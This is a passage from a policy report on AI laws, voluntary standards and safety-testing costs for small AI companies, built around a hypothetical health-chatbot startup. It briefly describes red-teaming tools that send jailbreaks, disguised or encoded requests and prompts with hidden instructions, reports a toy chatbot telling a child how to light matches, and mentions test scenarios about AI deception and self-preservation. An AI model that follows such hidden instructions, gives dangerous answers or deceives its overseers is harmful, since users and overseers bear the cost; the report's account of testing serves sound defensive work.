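| Who checks it | The browser, on every visit | Regulators, researchers and campaigners, now and then |
| What a fault looks like | A warning in place of the page | A banner that looks normal |
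| What a fault does for the site | Drives visitors away | Often increases the number who agree to tracking |
| Who feels the harm | The owner and the visitor | Mainly the visitor |

Customers will soon complain if a website's certificate expires, but an owner who hides the reject button on a cookie banner may hear nothing for years and earn more from advertising in the meantime. Website owners also pay for the consent tools, so a vendor that insisted on fair banners could lose business to one that did not.

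Programs can check certificates and, to some extent, cookie consent. Nouwens et al. and Dimova et al. both used programs to look for missing reject buttons. But a researcher's program can only list the sites without the button, whereas a browser can immediately block a page with a bad certificate.

Global Privacy Control is a signal that a browser sends automatically to tell websites not to sell or share the user's data, so the user's choice is already machine-readable. Yet *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) cites a study in which only 15% of publishers correctly recorded the opt-out in the industry's newer standard format. When a site ignores the signal, the page still loads as usual.

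AI testing tools resemble consent banners in that a startup can install one, run it carelessly or ignore the results, and its chatbot will look the same to customers. An automatic check at the point of use would be harder to ignore, but like a certificate, it could confirm only the narrow fact it was designed to test.

Nouwens and colleagues suggest that regulators focus on the vendors of consent tools. Five vendors supplied about 58% of the British sites that used such a tool in 2019, so correcting five products could fix more banners than pursuing thousands of website owners one at a time. Hosting companies similarly spread encryption by changing a default. They benefited because encryption made their service more attractive, but consent vendors would probably have to be forced to change theirs.

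## Laws and standards open to small AI developers

In the European Union, an AI developer's legal duties depend mainly on what its product is for, so a startup with ten employees can face the same core requirements as a multinational. California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws for developers of the most powerful models. These laws apply based on how much computing went into a model and how much its developer earns, so they exclude nearly every small company. A startup that still wants a baseline can choose among several voluntary standards, but not all of them involve testing the product.

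### European duties follow the use

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as recruitment, education or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, machine or toy, that must pass an assessment by an outside body.

A company that sells a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, check its data for bias, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and test for accuracy and security. It must record all this in technical documentation and run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product. Before the sale, it must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. For most of the listed purposes, the company does this assessment itself.

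A two-person startup whose software ranks job applicants will therefore have to meet all of these requirements, even though a large company whose chatbot suggests recipes will not.

FoloToy's toy bear Kumma is harder to classify under the AI Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, defines a safety component as one meant to protect health and safety, or one whose failure would endanger them. Kumma's chatbot was meant to entertain, but it arguably endangers health when its filters fail and it tells a child how to light matches. Even then, the bear would be high-risk only if European toy law required an outside body to assess it, and toymakers can often assess their own products if they follow recognised standards.

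Most AI startups sell no high-risk systems, so they have lighter duties. Since 2 August 2026, they have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and mark some synthetic content. They must also take steps to teach their staff about AI, although the Omnibus makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Small companies that make image and video apps must do more under a new ban. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits the sale of systems meant to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems made for other purposes if users could foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and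 acting on reports of abuse.

The ban makes no exception for small companies, and the Omnibus treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. The largest developers will probably set the state of the art, so their practices could become the legal minimum for a startup with three employees.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed for small firms

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most high-risk duties were due to apply. *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), by ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, gives the new dates. Duties for the listed purposes, such as recruitment, now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as toys and lifts begin on 2 August 2028.

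Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. These standards would set out in detail how to meet the law's general requirements, and a company that followed them could presume that it complied. In the earlier cost formula, the standards' writers would have borne much of the common cost C. Without the standards, every startup would have had to work out for itself what counted as adequate risk management.

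Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that the delay leaves the underlying obligations unchanged and that they take considerable time to prepare for. ACT says it asked for templates and practical tools but mostly got changes to the legal text.

The AI Act also has relief measures for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The Omnibus extended several of these measures to "small mid-caps", which ACT describes as companies with under 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover.

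| Relief | Before the Omnibus | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Short form for technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Simplified quality management | Firms with fewer than ten staff | All SMEs |
| Priority access to regulatory sandboxes | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Lower limits on fines | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |

Outside assessors must accept the short form, which gives it an advantage over the model plans that American meat plants received. A startup can still fill it in badly, and the form must cover every required element. Small companies can also use simpler quality management, but the Omnibus requires the same "degree of rigour" and level of protection.

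In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests its product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Small and medium-sized companies generally take part for free. A company that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the AI Act but is still liable for any damage it causes. Member states must have sandboxes running by 2 August 2027, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

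The Omnibus also allows the European AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, to open an EU-level sandbox with priority for small firms. The sandbox is only for systems that the AI Office supervises, chiefly those whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. ACT welcomed the sandbox as useful to companies in fields such as health and finance, but a health startup that builds on OpenAI's model would normally have to apply to a national sandbox.

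The Omnibus extended testing in real-world conditions outside a sandbox to high-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts. ACT reports that it also extended this option to AI for listed purposes such as recruitment, but companies could already test those systems this way.

The AI Act also requires assessors to reduce their fees for smaller companies. This does not help the recruitment startup, because it assesses its own product.

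The fine limits make a much bigger difference. A large company that breaches the high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the limit is whichever is lower, so a startup with €1 million in turnover would risk at most €30,000. Read literally, the rule sets a limit of zero for a startup with no turnover. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* also lists capped fines among the measures for small mid-caps.

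This relief may weaken deterrence less than it seems, because a startup with €2 million in assets could never have paid €15 million, though it could have paid more than €30,000. A regulator's power to order its product off the market is probably a more serious threat to such a company.

Application developers often cannot see how their supplier built or tested a model. The AI Act also addresses this problem, by requiring a company that sells a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its model supplier covering the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply. If a startup turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must also hand over documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing. The original developer can avoid this by clearly specifying that nobody may adapt its system for a high-risk use, and a startup would have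 little power to negotiate that term away.

Neither duty helps developers whose products are not high-risk. The startup whose AI shop assistant issues refunds would still have to rely on what its supplier chose to publish.

### Thresholds for companies that train models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the Omnibus left those rules unchanged. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The three American laws start to apply at 10²⁶ operations.

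These numbers are easier to compare as computing costs. The next table assumes that a rented chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours.

| Threshold | Operations | Approximate bill |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | $140,000 |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | $14 million |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | $140 million |

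These costs cover only the successful training run, not staff or failed attempts. Even so, a small model developer could reach the lowest European threshold with its seed funding, while only an exceptionally well-funded startup could reach the American threshold.

A developer above the lowest threshold must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Only developers above 10²⁵ operations must also evaluate the model for severe risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. An application developer that adapts another company's model generally takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a startup trains an existing model further on its own examples, uses far less.

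Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Early signatories included small firms such as the French startup Pleias, as well as Google and OpenAI. Signing is evidence that a company has adopted the code, but the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires no tests from a company with no model above 10²⁵ training operations. The chapter lets small companies comply in simpler ways, for example with less reporting, and ask the AI Office for support with evaluations.

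### Three American laws for the largest developers

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois based much of its law on the other two.

All three use the same two thresholds. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large frontier developer" if its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's original test for large developers was based on computing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

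The table is based on the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

| Duty | Everyone else | Frontier developer, up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | No | Yes | Yes |
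| Report critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier safety policy | No | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | No | Yes |
| Pay for a yearly outside audit | No | No | Illinois only, from 2028 |

The middle column covers frontier developers with less revenue. They must publish their website address, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A company could write this in an afternoon without testing the model.

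New York's amended law is also lenient toward smaller developers on enforcement. It requires every frontier developer to report critical incidents within 72 hours, but its main penalty clause covers only large ones, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing the $1 million penalty.

The revenue test counts affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary. Startups that fine-tune another company's model should not normally meet the computing test. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois Senate's version is less explicit because it counts the original training run without clearly stating who must have paid for it. Legislators probably did not mean to regulate a startup for a few days of fine-tuning, but a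 cautious founder might want a lawyer to confirm that the bill does not do so.

More companies will cross the computing threshold as chips improve. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it now, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Some of those 200 models may come from developers well behind the leaders.

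From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that they still describe companies at the frontier, which could mean raising the threshold. But the legislators also recorded their view that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need a separate law.

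### California's voluntary outside assessments

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two further bills about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 gives official recognition to "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the job of recognizing them to the Government Operations Agency, which has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. An earlier version would have created a new state AI commission instead.

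Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, and the California State Senate describes the framework as voluntary in a press release. The law takes effect in January 2027, but a startup may have to wait another year to find a state-designated auditor.

If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but does not settle the case. It can help a careful startup show that it took due care, without protecting a careless one that bought an audit. The law also requires the agency to let companies reuse similar audits where practicable, which would save money for a startup that also needs an audit for a customer.

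SB 813 doesn't subsidise the audits, and the organisations may charge market rates. The state also won't endorse the products they assess. The founder whose customers were more impressed by FDA approval than by statistics might get less help from a mark that its issuer says is not a recommendation.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) summarises a March 2026 version that required auditors to enrol, avoid conflicts of interest and protect confidential information. A registry would mainly help buyers who can't judge an auditor themselves. It could also raise auditors' costs and therefore their prices.

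### Four voluntary baselines

Much of the existing guidance is too long for a small company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that most AI frameworks are presented as broadly applicable but are implicitly designed for organisations with abundant resources. It concedes that its own earlier attempt to combine these frameworks is probably still burdensome for small organisations.

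Four baselines differ greatly in what they ask of a startup:

| Baseline | What it asks for | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for AI | An outside certification body | Procedures and records |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A process for finding and managing risks | Nobody | Nothing |
| Singapore's starter kit | Tests of the finished application | The developer, or a tester it hires | The system |
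| AIUC-1 | Safeguards for AI agents, with regular tests | An outside auditor | The system and the records |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires a company to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and review its own performance. The company must then consider a list of 38 controls and justify any it leaves out. Certification usually involves a two-stage audit, then a lighter audit each year until the certificate expires after three years.

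The auditor checks that the company has a sound process and follows it, and may ask to see test results. But the standard sets no minimum score for any product. A maker of talking toy bears could document how it decides what to test, follow that procedure, and still never test what the bear says about matches. The standard is also not one of those written to give companies a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act.

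ISO/IEC 42001 will probably spread as ISO 27001 did, mainly because corporate buyers demand it. There seems to be no public count of its certificates by company size, so nobody can yet calculate an uptake rate like the one for Cyber Essentials.

The American standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The "measure" function includes testing the system, but the company chooses the tests. A 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests more than 200 actions, which illustrates CSET's point about resources.

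NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is free and a company can use any part of it, but NIST doesn't certify companies that do. A startup can therefore claim to follow the framework after doing very little, and surveys of its uptake, like surveys of AI principles, would have trouble separating these companies from those that apply it seriously. Following NIST's guidance can still help a company legally. Texas's AI law, for example, gives some companies a defence if they discover their own violations through red teaming, or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's generative AI supplement.

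Singapore's starter kit for testing language model applications is much closer to what a small application developer needs. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a draft in May 2025. It covers four common problems: false statements, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data and vulnerability to malicious prompts. For each, it explains how to design a test and interpret the results. Developers can run many of the tests with Moonshot, a free tool.

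A malicious-prompt test for the shop's refund assistant might include emails with hidden instructions. The startup would have to write examples that involve refunds, because a general set would not contain them, and then decide how many failures it could accept. Like free DNA screening software, the kit reduces the common cost C but not the specific cost L.

The kit drew on a pilot in which specialist testers examined applications from 17 organisations. The pilot suggests that the methods are workable, but it is not evidence that small firms use them without help. No one checks whether a company acts on the results.

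AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup founded to insure them. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor reviews the developer's safeguards, and testers attack the agent at least every three months. This makes AIUC-1 the strictest of the four in checking whether the product works as claimed.

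Frequent testing suits products that change often, but it makes AIUC-1 costly to maintain. Early certificate holders include the voice company ElevenLabs and the software company UiPath, neither of which is small. The standard's publisher profits when companies want certificates and insurance. It also loses money when an insured agent causes harm, which gives it a reason to make the tests meaningful, but no one has yet published enough insurance claims data to show that certified agents are safer.

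CSET recommends a few first steps for companies that can't afford any of this. The steps are meant for small organisations that adopt AI rather than develop it, but several also suit developers. A company should choose a limited use, give the system access only to the data it needs, restrict what the system can do on its own and try it with a small group first. The company should also read how the supplier tested the model, then check the supplier's claims under realistic conditions.

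Limiting what the system can do is especially useful for a small developer, because an assistant that can do less needs fewer tests. CSET also expects one person at a small organisation to hold several roles, and suggests outside partners for independent review. It lists some advantages of being small, such as closer contact with customers and quicker responses to problems. But it gives no data on whether organisations that follow its advice have fewer incidents.

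### The dispute over exemptions and differing laws

Groups that represent startups argue that AI laws favour large companies. In S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025), policy experts at the advocacy group Engine said the audit and transparency requirements for foundation models in New York's RAISE Act would make it harder for startups to build AI products.

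The amended law does little to support this claim. It doesn't require an outside audit, and companies with revenue of $500 million or less have only the basic duties. Illinois does require audits, but only of companies above the revenue threshold. Even a $1 million audit would cost one of those companies less than 0.2% of its revenue.

Startups could still be affected indirectly. Model suppliers might pass on their costs, though a supplier with thousands of customers can spread them thinly. Customers may also ask small companies for similar evidence. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* predicts that most businesses will notice the RAISE Act through checks on their suppliers and higher expectations about managing risk. Many micro firms came to need Cyber Essentials through similar demands from customers.

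Lawyers disagree about how far the state laws conflict. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and an effective national standard. The laws share thresholds and most duties, but California allows 15 days to report an incident while New York allows 72 hours, and only Illinois requires an audit. These differences do not affect a ten-person company that builds on someone else's model.

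The argument that state AI laws form a burdensome patchwork is stronger for laws about particular uses of AI. S&P Global Market Intelligence reports that state legislators introduced about 1,370 AI bills by July 2025, and that 38 states adopted around 100 measures. Many concern a single field, such as insurance, property sales or mental health care, so no startup has to follow them all, but each has to find out which ones apply to it.

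Texas prohibits discrimination by AI only where it is intentional, while Colorado's law, as it stood in September 2025, also covered discriminatory effects. A startup with a hiring tool could test for those effects once and use the same evidence in both states. Meeting the strictest rule everywhere may therefore cost less than running a separate compliance programme for each of the 50 states. This doesn't work when states require different documents or their rules contradict each other.

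A common rule would not save money for every company either. Suppose an assessment takes 60 hours for the first state and 8 hours for each additional state. A startup selling in ten states would need 132 hours. A national rule that took 60 hours to meet would save it 72 hours, but one that took 150 hours would add 18. For a startup selling in only one state, the 60-hour rule would save nothing and the 150-hour rule would add 90 hours.

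Supporters of stricter laws worry about exempt products. In the debate over Colorado's law, groups including Consumer Reports and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that hidden algorithms increasingly determine who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Being wrongly rejected by an algorithm harms a person about as much whether the company behind it is large or small.

The next table applies the main laws to four small companies.

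| Product of a small company | EU AI Act | The three American frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Talking toy built on another firm's model | Transparency duties; possibly high-risk from August 2028 | None |
| Software that ranks job applicants | High-risk duties from December 2027 | None |
| Shop assistant that issues refunds | Transparency duties | None |
| Model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Systemic-risk duties | Basic facts and incident reports |

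Risky products do escape the American frontier laws, as the critics say, but mainly for reasons other than the revenue threshold. Without the threshold, the toymaker would still have no duties under these laws because it never trained a frontier model. The laws also define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A toy bear that harmed one child at a time would not meet that definition, even if a large frontier developer such as Google made it.

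Because of the revenue threshold, the last company in the table could release a very powerful model in America without publishing any safety tests. It could probably afford to run some, since its investors would have spent roughly $140 million on computing.

Exemptions based on staff numbers are harder to defend on safety grounds, because software lets a small staff affect many people. As of September 2025, Colorado's law excused businesses with fewer than 50 employees from risk assessments, but a startup with ten employees could screen 100,000 job applicants. The number of people affected would be a better measure of possible harm, though a new company may not be able to predict that number.

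California's 2025 companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators of any size to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to take extra precautions with users they know to be children. It does not require them to prepare a frontier safety policy or pay for an audit.

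## The safety budget of a ten-person AI company

Singapore's starter kit and the other voluntary baselines list safety work but not what it costs. A hypothetical company can illustrate the cost. It has ten employees and $1 million in annual revenue, and it sells a chatbot that gives health advice. It buys the underlying model from a large supplier, which comes with some safeguards, but nobody else will test the finished product.

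The budget covers the company's first year. It compares the cost of making every test, filter and template in-house with the cost of using the free ones now available.

### What a test run and a working day cost

Published costs for running AI tests range from a few dollars to six figures. Tests that ask simple questions cost very little. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports spending $5.35 on 16,564 calls to eight models. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tested six models on a guessing game for $363, less than the cost of a day of a researcher's time. Time was a bigger constraint than money, since two of the models took more than 20 hours to finish.

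Agents cost more to test because each task takes many steps. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents on 21,730 tasks across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of roughly $800 for testing one agent on eight benchmarks, at least seven of them from the same leaderboard. The leaderboard's closest test to a health chatbot is a customer-service benchmark in which the agent handles airline bookings. One full run of that benchmark costs between $0.31 and $180, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The price depends on the model, the software around it and how much text the agent may use.

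The main experiments in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cost about $160,000, at the top of the range. They were research into better tests, and a ten-person company does not need to repeat them.

*Risky-Bench* (2026) gives a more useful price estimate of $50 to $500 per model for testing the safety of agents on about 1,000 tasks of 20 turns each. The upper figure looks too low, because multiplying the paper's token counts by its listed prices gives $1,050 for the most expensive model. The budget therefore uses $50 and $1,050, and assumes four rounds of tests a year.

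A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so a company may need to repeat its tests, which can multiply these bills. Hugging Face calculates that running the leaderboard eight times would raise its bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. But a single run can easily miss a rare failure. If a chatbot answers a dangerous question safely 95% of the time, one run has a 5% chance of catching the failure, while eight independent runs have a 34% chance. A small company can keep the bill down by repeating only the most dangerous test questions.

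The budget values staff time at $500 a day. This rate follows from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, in which Wu and Liu (2023) priced 20 days of work at their self-driving vehicle startup, PerceptIn, at $10,000. Many American engineers cost more, but even at $500, a day of work costs more than many test runs.

### Finding the hazards and testing for them

The company begins by writing down who will use the chatbot, for what, and how it could hurt them. A parent might ask how much paracetamol to give a toddler, or a man with chest pain might ask which antacid to buy. Working alone, the company might spend 5 to 15 days on this.

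*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, for the safety of AI products. The company could start with the benchmark's published hazard categories as a checklist. But it still has to work out what its own users will ask, so the budget allows 4 to 10 days even with a list.

For the safety evaluation, the company needs test questions, software that sends them to the chatbot and records the replies, and a way to mark the replies. The budget allows 25 to 60 staff days for the company to do this on its own, plus 5 to 15 days from a doctor or other clinician at an assumed $1,000 a day.

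Shared software removes much of the engineering work in testing. Setting up a single existing benchmark could take someone a week before Kapoor and colleagues built their common test software, and now takes hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a similar free framework. A developer supplies questions, a method for getting answers and a method for scoring them, and Inspect runs the test and keeps the logs.

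Inspect also gives users more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and an engineer can start many of them with one command. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, maintains the collection but does not vouch for everything in it. Its latest release, *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), came out on 23 November and is still labelled beta. The page for Inspect Evals' *MedCalc-Bench*, a test of medical calculations, carries a warning to review the outside code before running it.

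Two tests fit this company better than a general one. One is Inspect Evals' version of *HealthBench*, which measures how well a model handles realistic conversations about health. OpenAI developed the original with 262 physicians from 60 countries.

VERA-MH covers one hazard in much more depth, namely how a chatbot responds to someone who may be suicidal. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe how it works:

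1. A model plays the user, following one of 100 invented personas. Clinicians set the mix at 30 high-risk, 30 medium-risk, 30 low-risk and 10 with no risk.
2. The simulated user talks to the chatbot for up to 30 turns. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, or 200 in all.
3. A second model judges each conversation by answering up to 35 narrow questions, mostly yes or no. They cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and kept to the limits of an AI.
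4. The software adds up the ratings and shows which questions the chatbot failed.

The clinicians' ratings agreed with one another at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's ratings agreed with the clinicians' at least as well. That supports using a model as the judge, though the clinicians did not always agree. All nine people behind the paper work at Spring Health, a mental health company, so outside replication would be valuable.

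VERA-MH examines only the chatbot's text, so the company must do its own tests of the pop-up with a helpline number and the transfer to a nurse. It must also write questions about toddlers' doses and chest pain, and have a clinician mark the answers. With the shared tests, the budget is 10 to 25 staff days and 2 to 6 clinician days.

Red teaming is a search for failures that a fixed set of questions would miss. The budget allows 10 to 30 days for it if the company devises all its own attacks, and 5 to 15 days if it uses free tools. Either way, red teaming also needs as much computing as the safety evaluation.

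One of the free tools is Nvidia's garak, which sends a model large numbers of known attacks and uses automatic detectors to flag bad replies. Microsoft's PyRIT is more of a toolkit for building attacks. Engineers can use it to disguise a request, for example by translating or encoding it, to press the chatbot over several turns, and to score the results.

Petri goes further by letting a model conduct the attack. An employee writes a short instruction in plain English, which for this company might be "Pose as the father of a feverish two-year-old. After several messages, mention that the child's grandmother has already given one dose." An auditor model then holds the conversation, adapting to the replies, and a judge model scores the transcript.

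Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the tool with 111 scenarios and 36 scoring scales. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. Version 3.0 lets users change the auditor and the system under test separately. An add-on makes tests more realistic, but Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes it as a tool for coding agents, so it would not help much here.

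Many of Petri's standard scenarios are about deception and self-preservation, which matter less to a parent asking about a fever. Anthropic calls the scenarios "examples rather than recommendations" and advises users to have people read transcripts to check the judge's scores. So the company must write its own scenarios and read some of the results.

AILuminate also tests resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. All 39 models that MLCommons tested did worse under attack than on their ordinary safety rating. The draft test, version 0.5, covers only single exchanges in English, and MLCommons warned that its automatic scoring made too many errors for high-stakes decisions.

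### Filters, monitoring and incidents

An input filter checks a user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. To build a filter without outside help, the company would have to collect and label thousands of examples and train a small model on them, all within the 20 to 50 days its safety budget allows.

Free filters reduce this to perhaps 5 to 12 days. Meta's Llama Guard sorts text into a fixed set of unsafe categories. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says that gpt-oss-safeguard instead lets the company write its own rules. For example, a rule could flag any reply that gives a child's dose without first asking the child's weight. OpenAI makes gpt-oss-safeguard, so the guide's comparison with Llama Guard is not independent.

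OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes two open-weight safety models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, under a licence that allows commercial use. Both handle only text, so neither can check images, such as a photograph of a rash. McKay reports in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* that OpenAI also acknowledges the models have weaknesses compared with traditional filters trained on large datasets.

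A developer can sometimes use ready-made rules. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set for protecting teenagers. The health company would still have to write the medical rules and check how often the filter wrongly blocks a harmless question.

Free and home-made filters both need computing power, so the budget uses the same computing figures for each. The company might pay a hosting service an assumed $500 a year to check messages one at a time. Renting an Nvidia A10 chip around the clock instead would cost about $13,100 a year, at Hugging Face's figure of $1.50 an hour.

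For a company that uses shared tools, monitoring takes more staff time than any other task in the budget. Suppose the chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day, the filters flag 5 to 10 of them, and a person spends five minutes on each. That adds up to 19 to 38 working days a year. If only one conversation in a thousand is dangerous, nine of the 10 daily flags in the high case are false alarms, and a tired reviewer may start dismissing flags without reading them.

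ROOST (2025), a non-profit that makes free safety software, announced two tools for this work. Staff use Coop to review flagged material and Osprey to investigate patterns of abuse. ROOST also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard. Its *Coop for Kyodo* describes a small team that uses Coop. With these tools, the company would not have to build a review system, which might take 10 to 25 days, but it would still need 4 to 10 days to adapt them to a chatbot. The tools do not shorten the reviews. The company must also protect the privacy of users whose health conversations its staff read.

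A template can list the roles and steps for incident response, but the company has to decide who may switch off the chatbot on a Sunday night and how to reach everyone who received a wrong dose. The company should then rehearse the plan. The budget allows 6 to 15 days for this work without a template and 4 to 10 with one.

### Documentation and outside review

The documentation should record what the chatbot is for, how the company tested it and where it fails. Writing it might take 8 to 20 days from scratch, or 5 to 12 with shared formats. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a template for reporting tests, including what resources a test needs and how the tester measured its cost. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format for results and software that can convert Inspect logs into it. The company would still have to write a frank account of the product's weaknesses itself.

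The last item is outside review. The budget assumes a fee of $10,000 to $40,000 for a clinician and a security tester, plus 3 to 10 staff days to answer their questions. The reviewers have to examine the company's particular chatbot in any case, but if the company uses common tools, they can read its logs without learning its private software. The budget assumes that this cuts the fee by a quarter and the staff time to 2 to 6 days.

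### The total

Each range runs from the low case to the high case. The sourced day rate of $500 applies throughout.

| Task | Staff days alone | Staff days with shared tools | Cost alone | Cost with shared tools | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses and hazards | 5–15 | 4–10 | $2,500–7,500 | $2,000–5,000 | Days assumed |
| Safety evaluation | 25–60 | 10–25 | $17,700–49,200 | $7,200–22,700 | Price per run sourced; days, clinician and number of runs assumed |
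| Red teaming | 10–30 | 5–15 | $5,200–19,200 | $2,700–11,700 | Price per run sourced; days and number of runs assumed |
| Filters | 20–50 | 5–12 | $10,500–38,100 | $3,000–19,100 | High computing price sourced; low one and days assumed |
| Monitoring | 29–63 | 23–48 | $14,500–31,500 | $11,500–24,000 | Days assumed |
| Incident response | 6–15 | 4–10 | $3,000–7,500 | $2,000–5,000 | Days assumed |
| Documentation | 8–20 | 5–12 | $4,000–10,000 | $2,500–6,000 | Days assumed |
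| Outside review | 3–10 | 2–6 | $11,500–45,000 | $8,500–33,000 | Days and fees assumed |
| **Total** | **106–263** | **58–138** | **$68,900–208,000** | **$39,400–126,500** | |

Shared tools save $29,500 in the low case and $81,500 in the high case, about two-fifths of the bill in each. They lower the high-case bill to $126,500, whereas in the report's first example sharing lowered a similar bill, $200,000, to $61,500. This company saves less because much more of its safety work is specific to its own product. Monitoring and outside review, which the tools hardly shorten, make up about half of the remaining bill.

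Even with shared tools, the company spends 4% to 13% of its revenue on safety. The work takes between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of one employee's year. Computing accounts for only $900 in the low case and $21,500 in the high case. As a rough check, *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) repeats a claim that evaluation can easily take 10% to 15% of what a company spends on running its models. If this company spent $100,000 a year running its model, evaluation would take $10,000 to $15,000, which is within the estimated range for computing.

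The estimate depends far more on staff time than on the price of a test. If a staff day cost $1,000 instead of $500, the cost with shared tools would rise to between $68,400 and $195,500, but the tools would still save a little over 40%.

### PerceptIn's twenty-fold overrun

The number of days could also be badly wrong. PerceptIn's case is a warning, although its figures are easy to misread. Weiyue Wu, the startup's chief operating officer, and Shaoshan Liu, its chief executive, knew the costs first-hand but also had a business interest in simpler rules.

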